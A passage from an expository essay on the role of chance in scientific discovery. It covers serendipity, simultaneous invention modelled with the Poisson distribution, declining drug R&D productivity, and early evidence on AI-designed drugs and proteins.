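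Some discoveries clearly required a particular tool, since nobody could have seen cells without a microscope, but having the tool was not always enough. Physicists had been using discharge tubes for nearly forty years when Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895. Two men in Philadelphia had made an X-ray photograph by accident in 1890, but recognised it only after Röntgen's announcement. Penicillin does not fit the pattern well either, because the culture dish and nutrient jelly Fleming used had been around for about forty years.

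It is also hard to tell from a list of successes how much the tools contributed. Krauss defines major discoveries partly by their lasting impact, so the list leaves out studies in which someone tried a new instrument and found nothing. Suppose that 90% of major discoveries used a new tool. If 90% of all studies also used one, studies with new tools were no more likely to produce a major discovery than studies without them. If only 10% of all studies did, they were 81 times as likely. The list alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Tools are common in science. In *Redefining the scientific method*, an earlier study of major discoveries, statistical methods alone played a part in 62% of them.

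The same problem affects Krauss's advice on how to create tools. He studied the ten tools that had led to the most Nobel-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope and PCR, a method of copying DNA. Most cost their inventors less than $1,000 in today's money, and the inventors typically began by trying to overcome a limit of an earlier tool. Eight of the ten tools came from people with degrees in more than one field, compared with 54% for other Nobel discoveries. But even if such training made no difference, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 9% of the time. And no one knows how many other researchers tried to overcome a tool's limits and failed.

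A list of successes leaves out people who had the same accident but missed the discovery. The sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox compared both outcomes by interviewing two medical researchers of the 1950s who had separately injected rabbits with the enzyme papain and seen the rabbits' ears flop over. One dropped the matter because his main research was going well. The other also gave up at first, but he returned to it years later, compared treated and untreated ears side by side, and found that the enzyme had altered the cartilage.

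Chance encounters in libraries have been studied on a much larger scale. In the 1980s, many North American universities adopted new cataloguing rules that changed the order of journals on the shelves, so scientists looking for a familiar journal came upon unfamiliar ones. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) compared the work of about 520,000 scientists at 115 universities before and after the change. The new shelving led to more innovative papers from scientists who were more open to unfamiliar work, but those with deep experience in one area gained little. This is better evidence about causes than a list of discoveries, because the scientists did not choose the new shelving and the data include people who gained nothing from it.

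Krauss's study still gives good reason to think new instruments make discoveries possible, even if who makes them and when often depend on luck. AI could then speed up discovery by helping to design instruments, even if it is no better than people at guessing where to look. A *Nature* review of Krauss's book, listed on the page for *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (Krauss, 2026), argues that AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools.

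### Noticing what nobody asked for

Louis Pasteur said that in observation chance favours only prepared minds. A scientist has to know what normally happens to notice when something else does, and the surprise has to be close enough to what the scientist understands to be worth pursuing. Ross and her co-authors illustrate this by quoting a joke that Fleming would have reacted differently to a mould singing a chorus from *Mamma Mia*.

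Corneli and his co-authors list six steps a computer system would need to make a chance discovery: perception, attention, interest, explanation, bridge and valuation. Fleming saw the dish, picked out the clear area, thought it worth investigating, and attributed it to a substance from the mould. The bridge links the explanation to a use, and valuation is the judgement that the use is worthwhile. Fleming only partly made this link, and the Oxford team later showed how valuable penicillin was. An AI system could fail at any of these steps, even with perfect sensors.

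Pek van Andel, who collected hundreds of cases of serendipity, doubted that a computer could do this. He argued that an event is no longer serendipity once a programmer has planned for it, so a program can only alert a person that something unforeseen has happened. But a programmer can tell a system to investigate departures from its predictions without knowing what they will be. Fleming's training had similarly prepared him for dissolving bacteria in general, though nobody had planned for this mould.

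Most unexpected results are errors, and checking them takes time. Suppose an automated laboratory runs 100,000 experiments, of which ten each show a new phenomenon and 1,000 look odd because of contamination or faulty equipment. A system that flags every odd result would flag 1,010. If each takes a day to check, each discovery would take 101 days of checking. A system that could dismiss nine-tenths of the errors while keeping all ten real effects would need only 11 days per discovery. Greater intelligence would therefore yield far more discoveries per day of checking, even if the phenomena still turned up by chance.

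Laboratories may instead discard whatever looks odd. *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, an opinion essay, warns that automated pipelines filter out noise and outliers, and that they register surprise only if someone has made it one of their measures. Such a pipeline would have classed Fleming's dish as a spoiled sample. People with fixed goals do the same. In *Serendipity and the Rewriting of History*, the astrophysicist Arnold Rots recalls noticing with a colleague in 1973 that several galaxies contained much more mass than anyone could see. He put this aside because his thesis was about gas. Vera Rubin later pursued the same puzzle, which became the evidence for dark matter.

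Automated laboratories give some support to the warning. In 2023 the makers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In about two-thirds of the cases, they argued, the product was probably a known material in which different atoms share the same positions at random. The lab's software had matched the X-ray measurements to the ordered structures of the target compounds and missed signs that the products were something else.

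Software can do better when its designers build it to look for oddities. *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity* (2022) notes that astronomers now have too much data to look through by eye. Giles and Walkowicz (2019) wrote a program that grouped stars by how their brightness changed and flagged those that fitted no group. It flagged Boyajian's Star, whose strange dimming volunteers had spotted earlier, although it wasn't programmed to look for any particular kind of dimming. It flagged under 4% of the stars in each batch of data, but that still left thousands for people to check, and some were flagged only because of faults in the data.

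The most direct evidence comes from a chemistry robot at the University of Glasgow. Grizou and colleagues (2020) had it mix oils into droplets that move about in water, and gave it no result to aim for. It repeatedly picked a droplet behaviour at random, used its earlier results to choose the recipe most likely to produce it, and recorded what happened. It found about ten times as much variety in behaviour as a random search with the same number of experiments. Its runs also led to the observation that some droplets respond suddenly to slight changes in temperature, which the chemists then investigated. Nobody had predicted this effect, but the search method had made unexpected observations more frequent. It was still mostly the chemists who judged what was interesting and explained it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, treat curiosity and surprise in artificial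 scientists as open problems.

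## The telephone: what simultaneous invention shows about luck

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for the rival inventors Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US patent office for almost identical telephones. Bell's lawyer applied for a patent, while Gray's submitted a caveat, a notice that reserved an invention still in development. The office recorded Bell's application as its fifth filing of the day and Gray's caveat as its thirty-ninth, although people still argue about which arrived first. Gray's lawyer thought the telephone "was not worth serious attention" and advised him to drop his claim, and Bell got the patent. According to Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, at least three other people had built working telephones years earlier.

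The telephone is a case of multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery. It would have come at about the same time without Bell, whereas penicillin might have come much later without one contaminated dish. Luck had a lot to do with who became rich and famous from the telephone, but much less to do with whether people got telephones.

### The catalogues of multiple discovery

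In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of multiple discovery. Four observers found sunspots in 1611, for example, and two astronomers separately predicted Neptune's existence in 1846. Robert Merton, another sociologist, examined 264 cases in 1961. He noted that scholars had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery for centuries.

All three concluded that discoveries come when the prerequisites exist. Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He regarded discoveries made only once as the exceptions that need explaining. Many of them would have been made more than once if rivals had not heard the news and stopped.

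Simultaneous invention weakens the chance claim. If discoveries were accidents that could happen to anyone at any time, two people would seldom make the same one within a few months of each other. Existing knowledge evidently limits what people can discover next.

But even Merton, the leading advocate of inevitability, thought that it depended on the number of attempts. He warned that if funders tried to avoid duplication by paying only one team per problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable". Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

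### Does technology follow a fixed order?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of evidence. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and they argue that these dependencies, together with economic incentives, lead people to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. They cite the modern process for smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered in 1886, and the Aztecs, who had irrigation, currency, street grids and the number zero when the Spanish arrived, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. They also argue that people invent things soon after they become possible. By their estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained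 GPT-4 in 2022. They conclude that people can hasten or delay the full automation of work but cannot prevent it.

The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that the company needs scarce talent and so benefits if engineers believe the outcome is settled. Drago also has an interest, since he co-founded another AI company and wants developers to build tools that assist workers instead of replacing them. Neither side's motives show who is right about the history.

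Drago accepts that inventions have prerequisites, but points out that many are possible at any one time and people can choose among them. Nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, and builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. He also objects that the theory is impossible to refute if its defenders can say that any technology a society neglected must not have offered a decisive advantage.

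Drago has the stronger argument about order. Bell and Gray knew the same science and hoped to sell to the same telegraph industry, so their near-tie shows that people with similar knowledge and incentives reach similar results. It does not show that every society would take the same route. The Aztec wheel is a particularly good counterexample because Barnett and his co-authors list the wheel among the technologies developed by separate civilisations.

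However, the two sides agree more about speed than they seem to, and neither view supports the rate claim. Mechanize's founders want to hasten automation, and Drago credits deliberate investment with making both solar power and modern AI arrive sooner.

### Price, Simonton and the Poisson distribution

Coincidences like that of Bell and Gray can also arise from luck alone. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Many men grab the same apple as someone else, and many apples stay on the tree.

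Suppose that N people independently attempt a discovery that is ripe, meaning that its prerequisites exist, and that each has a small probability p of success. The average number of successes is μ = Np. The chance that exactly k people succeed is then very close to

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. For k = 0 it gives e^(−μ), the chance that everyone fails. The table applies the formula to 1,000 ripe discoveries and sets the results beside the cases in Merton's 1961 catalogue.

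| Times people make the discovery | Mean of 1 | Mean of 3 | Merton's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 50 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | 149 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 224 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 224 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 168 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 185 | 17 |

If the number of times each discovery is made follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, people miss 37% of the discoveries and make 26% of them twice or more. Price noticed that Merton's counts were close to this. Simonton, who extended Campbell's theory of blind variation, later found a similar pattern in a catalogue of more than 1,400 cases.

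The fit counts against strict inevitability. If ripe discoveries almost always got made, μ would be high, and triples would be about as common as doubles, as in the column for a mean of 3. In Merton's catalogue, doubles are more than three times as common as triples. The formula makes the ratio of triples to doubles equal to μ/3, so his 51 triples and 179 doubles imply a mean of about 0.85. At that mean, people would miss 43% of ripe discoveries, and discoveries made once would outnumber multiples. Merton's numbers are therefore hard to reconcile with his view that multiples are the normal case.

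The number of missed discoveries is an extrapolation. Nobody can count them, and the catalogues contain only multiples, so the first two rows depend entirely on the model being right.

### What more attempts would achieve

Suppose AI tripled the number of attempts without changing the hit rate, raising the mean number of successes per discovery from 1 to 3. Of the 1,000 ripe discoveries, the number that everyone misses would fall from 368 to 50, and the share made at least twice would rise from 26% to 80%. Successes would triple from 1,000 to 3,000, but the number of different discoveries would rise by only half, from 632 to 950. More than two-thirds of the successes would repeat what someone else had found.

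For a fixed stock of discoveries, then, scaling up research brings quickly diminishing returns. But the stock grows, because each discovery can supply a missing prerequisite for others, and the extra attempts bring discoveries sooner. If successes at some problem come at random but average one a decade, the average wait for the first is ten years. At three a decade, it is three years and four months. A chain of such problems, each of which must be solved before work on the next can start, would on average take a third as long, even though most of the extra successes were repeats.

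Repeated discoveries also have some value. Merton pointed out that an independent second discovery helps confirm the first and makes other scientists more likely to notice it. Some findings are published but have no effect until someone discovers them again.

Ability matters in this model as well. Simonton found that more eminent scientists took part in more multiple discoveries, and the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in about 30. Kelly compares such people to players who buy many lottery tickets. Merton thought that a genius makes the discoveries that a considerable number of less talented scientists would eventually have made between them. If so, discovery can be a lottery even though some people discover far more than others, and a more capable AI could hold more tickets.

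### How common multiples really are

A catalogue of simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers evidence that includes them. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein structure they solve in a shared database, usually before publication, and in 2.9% of cases more than one team had been working independently on the same protein. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar risk of about 2.5% per project. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patents.

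Important inventions, by contrast, often have rivals. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, looked for rival efforts to about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found them for 105 of the inventions, counting serious failed attempts and workable descriptions. For 72 inventions, or 38% of the total, more than one effort succeeded or came close.

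In the Poisson model, Potter's 38% corresponds to a mean of about 0.9, close to the figure from Merton's catalogue. The 2.9% for proteins corresponds to a mean of 0.06, which would leave 94% of comparable results undiscovered. Tripling the attempts at such results would multiply the number of different findings by about 2.8, with very little repetition. These figures are rough, and the second mean is probably too low, since researchers who learn that someone has beaten them to a result often abandon their work before anyone can count it. Still, the figures suggest that duplication would limit the gains from AI mostly on famous problems, and much less in ordinary research.

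Clancy makes the same contrast using time. If the chance that someone else will publish an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody will within twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, it is 12%. He concludes that the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter's list includes some such inventions and still has many multiples, but Potter calls this weak evidence because he did not separate them from the rest.

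Accidental discoveries may also be less likely to have a second discoverer. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley argues that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, and that the true exceptions often come from an accident or experimental error. Penicillin fits this description. If he is right, lists of simultaneous discoveries leave out the ones in which luck mattered most.

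### What counts as the same discovery

Any count of simultaneous inventors depends on how broadly the invention is described. A broad description can make an invention look inevitable, although nearly every invention is unique when described in enough detail. During the Second World War, six teams separately worked out a formula for when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Their versions differed in notation, assumptions and emphasis, and only two teams used the formula in their experiments, so the sixfold discovery is less impressive if we count what people did with the idea. Similarly, at least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Edison, but few of those bulbs were practical.

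Independence is hard to judge too. Thomas Hancock examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's vulcanised rubber before patenting a process for making it. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) treats the double-helix papers by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as independent discoveries of the structure of DNA. This is doubtful, because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements.

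Li and his co-authors also challenge the Poisson model. They searched millions of papers for those that had displaced an earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They counted a multiple whenever several papers displaced the same work. Large groups of co-discoverers were much more common than a Poisson distribution allows, and the researchers found the same long tail in Merton's and Simonton's catalogues and in the protein database. The last row of the table shows this excess on a small scale, with 17 cases where the model gives 4.

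A likely reason is that people do not spread their attention evenly. The most popular group of related proteins, for instance, drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If half of all ripe discoveries have a mean of 1.8 and the other half a mean of 0.2, the overall mean is still 1, but people miss 49% of the discoveries instead of 37%. Concentrating the same total effort on popular problems therefore leaves more discoveries unmade. AI systems would increase the share missed if they all favoured the same problems, and reduce it if they took up neglected ones.

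### Discoveries that came late

Some inventions appeared long after they became possible. People had cloth, paper and fire for centuries before the Montgolfier brothers flew a hot-air balloon in 1783. Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before Charles Townes combined them. Potter suspects that such delays are common.

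The Cold War was a rough test of what happens when two large groups of capable people work separately. Soviet and American mathematicians had limited contact and developed different subjects. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on problems of that kind.

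Long delays are what we would expect if invention works like a lottery, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that invention follows almost as soon as the prerequisites exist. If the average wait for a discovery is ten years once its prerequisites exist, about one in twenty will take more than thirty. With three times the rate of attempts, only about one in 8,000 would take that long. Overdue discoveries may be among the easiest for AI to bring forward, since they need only someone to try the right combination, not a new instrument or theory.

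## Drug discovery: more searching, fewer drugs for the money

A billion dollars of research bought far fewer new drugs in 2010 than in 1950, even though chemists had learned to make new compounds far faster and robots could test hundreds of thousands of them against a protein involved in a disease. If some discoveries need only someone to try the right combination, then trying many more combinations should bring many more discoveries. The drug industry did try many more, which makes its record some of the best evidence for the argument from chance.

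### The hundredfold decline

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's research spending, adjusted for inflation. The result halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a hundredfold fall in total. They named the trend Eroom's Law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's Law describes the opposite pattern in computer chips, where the number of transistors doubles about every two years.

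Research tools improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

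Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the FDA approved a steady 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, while spending per drug kept growing. The rate claim would also predict level output despite a great increase in effort, so it matters why output stayed level.

In their 2012 paper, Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes. New drugs have to improve on old ones, which stay on the market and become cheap when their patents expire. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because songwriters would struggle if every new song had to be better than the Beatles' songs and people could get those for almost nothing. Regulators tend to demand more evidence after each safety scandal and seldom ask for less later. Companies kept adding staff and projects while profits were high. And the industry overestimated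 how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in patients. Only this last cause bears directly on whether more attempts bring more discoveries. Cheap old drugs, cautious regulators and overspending would make each approval harder or more expensive even if researchers were getting better at finding useful compounds.

Scannell and Bosley argue that another common explanation, that researchers have already found the easy drugs, risks being circular, because the usual evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that each one costs more. Chemists still have plenty of compounds to make, and Scannell thinks there are also plenty of unused biological mechanisms for drugs to act on.

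The decline ended around 2010, and drugs per billion dollars have risen modestly since. Charles River, a company that runs laboratory tests for drugmakers, reports that 46 novel drugs were approved in 2025, up from 20 in 2005. But many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so each has fewer potential patients. The number of drugs in development has also grown faster than the number of approvals. The data company Citeline counted 5,995 in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*.

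Approval counts ignore differences in value between drugs. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that large companies earned a 7.0% return on their research in 2025, but only 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the new obesity treatments. This fits Taleb's view that a few trials bring much of the benefit.

Estimates of the cost of developing a drug differ widely. Deloitte puts the average cost from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated much lower costs for 2000 to 2018: $172.7 million for the successful drug alone, $515.8 million with the cost of failures, and $879.3 million when the cost of tying up capital for years is also included. By their figures, two-thirds of the money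 companies spend on development goes on drugs that fail, so a company that could recognise its failures sooner would save a great deal.

### Why a better test can be worth a thousandfold larger search

Companies cannot try every compound on patients, so they choose candidates by testing them on substitutes such as isolated proteins, cells in a dish or mice. Scannell and Bosley argue that the most important property of such a test is its predictive validity, meaning how closely its ranking of the candidates would match their ranking by results in patients. They measure this with a correlation, r, which is 1 if the test scores track the patient results perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

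A calculation simpler than theirs shows how much r matters. Suppose that a company tests N candidates and takes the one with the highest score into clinical trials. Let Y be a candidate's test score and Q its true quality in patients, both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) is 1. If both follow the usual bell curve, then

Q = rY + √(1 − r²) × Z

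where Z stands for everything about the candidate that the test misses. Z is unrelated to the score, so it averages zero even for the top scorer. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is therefore

r × (the expected highest of N random draws from the bell curve)

The expected highest draw is about 3.2 for 1,000 candidates and 4.9 for a million. With r = 0.4, the company can expect a quality of 1.3 from 1,000 candidates and 1.9 from a million. It could also expect 1.9 from the original 1,000 by using a test with r = 0.6. Testing a thousand times as many candidates therefore raises expected quality as much as increasing the correlation by 0.2. The highest draw grows slowly because extreme candidates are rare. Even a billion candidates would raise it only to about 6.1.

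Suppose also that a drug needs a quality above 3 to be approved, a standard that about one candidate in 740 meets. The table shows the chance that the chosen candidate meets that standard.

| Correlation r | Expected quality, best of 1,000 | Expected quality, best of 1,000,000 | Chance of approval, best of 1,000 | Chance of approval, best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
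| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 10% | 46% |

When the test is very poor, a thousandfold larger search achieves almost nothing. At r = 0.4, the larger search helps and gives a slightly better chance of approval than the better test does, because the true quality of a candidate chosen by a weak test depends more on luck. A company that makes both improvements does far better than one that makes only one.

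The Beatles problem also lowers the odds in this calculation. If cheap old drugs raise the required quality from 3 to 3.5, the chance that the best of 1,000 candidates at r = 0.4 is approved falls from 3% to just under 1%, even though the research is as good as before.

Scannell and Bosley set pass marks instead of picking the single best candidate, and calculated what share of passing candidates are truly good. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation between test results and patients' results by 0.1 improved this share more than testing ten times as many candidates. They suspect most people in drug discovery would think a difference of 0.1 too small to matter. In another calculation, where one candidate in ten was truly good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 tested. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6,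 70 candidates had to be tested to find a good one, and more of the candidates that passed were bad. An extra test can make the choice worse if it mostly repeats an earlier one and tracks patients' results poorly.

They suggest that this explains much of Eroom's Law, because good tests lead to effective drugs, which leave companies with less reason to keep using the tests. Animals with bacterial infections respond to drugs much as people do, so tests on them led to effective antibiotics. The patents on those antibiotics expired, and companies had little reason to look for more. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the tests are poor but scientists have nothing better to use. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors often tried new drugs on patients very early. They could test few drugs this way, but trying a drug on patients is the most valid test. Few people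 today would accept the risks those patients took.

This is still a hypothesis. To measure a test's predictive validity properly, researchers would have to give patients a large sample of candidate drugs, including those the test had rejected. But the recovery since 2010 fits the hypothesis fairly well. Scannell attributes the recovery partly to genetic methods, which have made good tests possible for some rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

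If Scannell and Bosley are right, larger searches helped, but worsening tests and rising standards cancelled the gain. The drug industry's record would then not support the rate claim, and it would count against the chance claim, because scientists can raise the hit rate by understanding a disease well enough to build a better test.

### Whether AI enlarges the search or improves the test

Investment in AI drug discovery was $8.4 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2023 figure, according to the consulting firm McKinsey, cited in KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. McKinsey found that companies spend the money mainly on designing molecules, where the technology works best, and less on the industry's main bottlenecks, such as proving that a drug works.

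Scannell's essay offers an economic reason for this. A company can patent a new molecule, but it cannot easily keep the profits from a better test. Once an early trial in patients shows that a mechanism identified by the test works, rivals can develop their own drugs that target it. The roughly 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials in 2018 had been chosen with cell and animal tests that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate. If AI makes molecules cheaper to design but does not improve the tests, companies may search through more molecules with diminishing returns.

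Scannell also doubted that AI could do much to improve the tests. AI systems learn from data, and for poorly understood diseases the data come from the same laboratory tests that have failed to identify good drugs. AI has advanced a lot since he wrote, but even a more capable model needs evidence about what happens in patients, which takes time to collect.

Some companies are now trying to predict trial results, which would raise r directly. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates patients from genetic data and tests a model of the drug on them. In July 2026 it sent Reuters its forecasts for several important trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were correct. This is promising but weak evidence. Four of the six drugs failed or showed little benefit, so predicting disappointment every time would have been right four times. Tossing a coin for each trial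 would have given about an 11% chance of getting at least five right.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

Drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in more patients. Regulators approve only about 12% of the drugs that enter trials, and according to KSL's report, this rate has changed little in decades.

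AI-designed drugs seem to do somewhat better in Phase 1. Heffernan, in *AI is finding drugs faster*, cites an analysis in *Cancer Treatment Reviews* that counted 129 AI-enabled drugs in human trials by March 2026 and put their Phase 1 success rate at 77.8%. About 70% of all drugs move on from Phase 1, according to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. But Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and most drugs that fail do so later, often because they don't help patients enough. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the early advantage may not last, citing a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI and that never got past an early trial.

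Phase 2 is a better test of whether AI can predict what works. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. If this advantage held and success in the other phases stayed the same, the overall approval rate, which has barely moved for decades, would rise from 12% to about 19%. But the clinical data are limited, and AI companies may have picked diseases and mechanisms that others already understood well.

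The best-known candidate is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. Heffernan writes that this took about 18 months, while the company says such work usually takes two and a half to four years. In a Phase 2 trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on placebo. Singh (2026) points out in *AI in drug discovery* that the trial had only 71 patients. They were split among a placebo group and three dosing schedules, with about 18 in each. Phase 3 began recruiting in September 2026, and its main results are not due before late 2029. Using AI saved perhaps one or two years of design work, but the trials will still take most of a decade.

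Whether the FDA has approved an AI-discovered drug depends on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count, and there is no agreed answer. AIAIAI.FYI's tracker lists none with full approval as of October 2026 and names zasocitinib as the closest, with a decision due in early 2027. But in September 2026 the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a bile duct cancer drug that Relay Therapeutics discovered with a mixture of computation, machine learning and laboratory work. Zasocitinib is also disputed, because its discoverers used physics simulations as well as machine learning.

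### Antibiotics and proteins in the laboratory

Laboratory results come much sooner and show more clearly that AI can raise the hit rate. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules they had tested on the bacterium *E. coli*, about 5% of which had stopped it from growing. The network then ranked some 6,000 compounds, most of them developed for other purposes. When the researchers tested 99 of the top-ranked compounds, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. Some of these probably resembled known antibiotics, but one, a former diabetes candidate that the researchers named halicin, was very different from existing antibiotics and cleared infections in mice. In 2025 James Collins, who co-led that project, and his colleagues reported on antibiotics that AI had designed from scratch. Chemists made 24 of the designs,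 and seven acted against bacteria.

Success in mice is stronger evidence for an antibiotic than for most drugs, because animal tests of infection predict human results well. The main obstacle to new antibiotics is money. A new one has to compete with cheap older antibiotics, including those derived from penicillin, and doctors try to keep it in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant. Even if AI finds many good antibiotics, companies may not develop them.

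The latest evidence about proteins comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026. Specialised AI models have been designing proteins for several years, but GPT-6.2 is a general-purpose language model. The researchers gave it the structures of five proteins involved in disease and marked the place on each where a small new protein should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins. For each shape, a specialised model then proposed a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Other specialised models helped choose which designs to make.

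OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of these designs and found that 35 of them, about 11%, attached to their targets. Success varied widely by target, with 18 of the 35 attaching to the protein IL-17A and only one to TrkA (Infobae, *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos*, 2026). In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 redesigned the parts of existing antibodies that attach to their target, and 128 of 182 new versions still attached. Modifying a protein that already works is evidently much easier than designing one from scratch.

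An 11% hit rate is far higher than chance would give, because a random protein sequence would almost never attach to a chosen spot. It is less clear how much GPT-6.2 adds to existing methods. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher rates, though these depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing and on what they count as attachment. Some scientists also suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. As evidence against this, OpenAI points to two sequences the model proposed for the same new shape. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching.

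Attachment is only an early step towards a drug. Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does. OpenAI accepts that researchers would still have to test whether the new proteins attach to other things, whether they are stable, and how they affect living tissue. Even a protein that passed all these tests might not help patients, since blocking the target might do little for the disease. The 11% measures how often designs pass one early test, but it gives no information about r, the correlation in the earlier calculation between that test and success in patients.

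Computer tests are even further from patients. On one set of computer challenges, 43.7% of an internal OpenAI model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. But OpenAI warned in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, that such tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins.

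### A widely cited result that MIT disavowed

The most striking evidence that AI speeds up discovery in a working company came from a materials study, and nobody should rely on it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) claimed that a large American firm had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order, which let him compare those who had it with those still waiting. The scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and 17% more product prototypes followed. He wrote that the best researchers gained the most because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

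The author was a doctoral student in economics at MIT. After an internal review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said he was no longer at MIT. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom he thanked in the paper for their guidance, had raised concerns with the university. They advised people not to rely on the paper's findings in academic or public discussion.

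The paper became well known partly because it seemed to answer the question that drug trials answer slowly. It described a randomised experiment that tracked AI's suggestions in a real company from the first idea to patents and prototypes, and it reported that better judgement about what to test made a large difference. Those conclusions closely match Scannell and Bosley's argument, but that is no reason to believe them. Because of MIT's decision, estimates of how much AI speeds up research in companies have to leave out the 44% figure and any later forecast that depends on it. The decision does not show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

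## Picbreeder and novelty search: when aiming at a goal prevents reaching it

A drug company learns little from a weak laboratory test about which compound to choose. Some measures of progress do more harm, because they lead a search away from its goal. Computer scientists call such a measure a deceptive objective. A Chinese finger trap, for example, is a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out, so they first have to push them further in to get free.

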